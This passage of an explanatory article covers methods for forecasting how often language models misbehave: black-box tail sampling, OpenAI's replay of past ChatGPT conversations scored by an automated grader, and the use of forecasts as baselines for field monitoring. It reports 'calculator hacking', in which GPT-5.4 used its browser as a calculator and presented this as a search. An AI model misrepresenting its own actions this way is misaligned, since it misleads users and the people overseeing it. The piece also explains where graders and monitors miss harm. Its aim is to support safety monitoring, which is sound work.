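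Steering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. A program starts with random prompts, keeps the tenth or so with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts and repeats. Four rounds that each keep a tenth reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 responses, the researchers estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers. But the prompts came from a formula, not from users, so Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

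#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI forecasts rates of bad behaviour from its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader then measured how often the new responses fell into 20 categories of bad behaviour. After release, the same grader checked real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

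OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the rates predicted by the replay. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

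The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can reduce.

A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay at the previous model's level, did about as well as the replay on average. For GPT-5.4, it was better in 9 of the 20 categories. The replay was more useful when rates changed substantially, doing better in 8 of 11 such categories.

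The replay also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

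### What a forecast can lend to field monitoring

A forecast can supply a baseline rate for a version that has no record yet. The operator could instead measure the baseline during the first weeks of use, but if the version was worse from the first day, its higher rate would become the baseline and never cause an alarm.

Calculator hacking shows how quickly field data can correct a bad forecast. In the first 10,000 responses checked, the forecast implied an average of 0.17 cases, while the actual rate implied 3.5. An alarm set to go off at two cases would have had a 1% chance of a false alarm if the forecast had been right, and an 87% chance of revealing the error at the actual rate.

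A forecast is less suitable as a baseline for detecting small rises. If the forecast is one case per 100,000 messages, checking about three million messages is enough to detect a rate 1.5 times as high. But half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, so many alarms would come from forecast errors. It seems best to use the forecast to catch large surprises at release, then switch to a measured baseline. The measured baseline will also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions.

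A forecast and field data can also agree when both are wrong. If the grader misses half of all bad responses both before and after release, the forecast and observed rates will match, but both will be half the true rate.

Forecasts don't cover conditions that nobody sampled. Suppose the chat service adds a tool that 1% of conversations use, and one in 10,000 of those conversations ends in harm. This would double the service's overall rate of harm from one to two per million conversations. Neither replaying conversations from before the tool existed nor extrapolating from their riskiest queries would reveal the problem. If the classifier recognised the new kind of harm, a separate count for conversations that use the tool could reveal it on the first day, when about 1,000 of them would be harmful.
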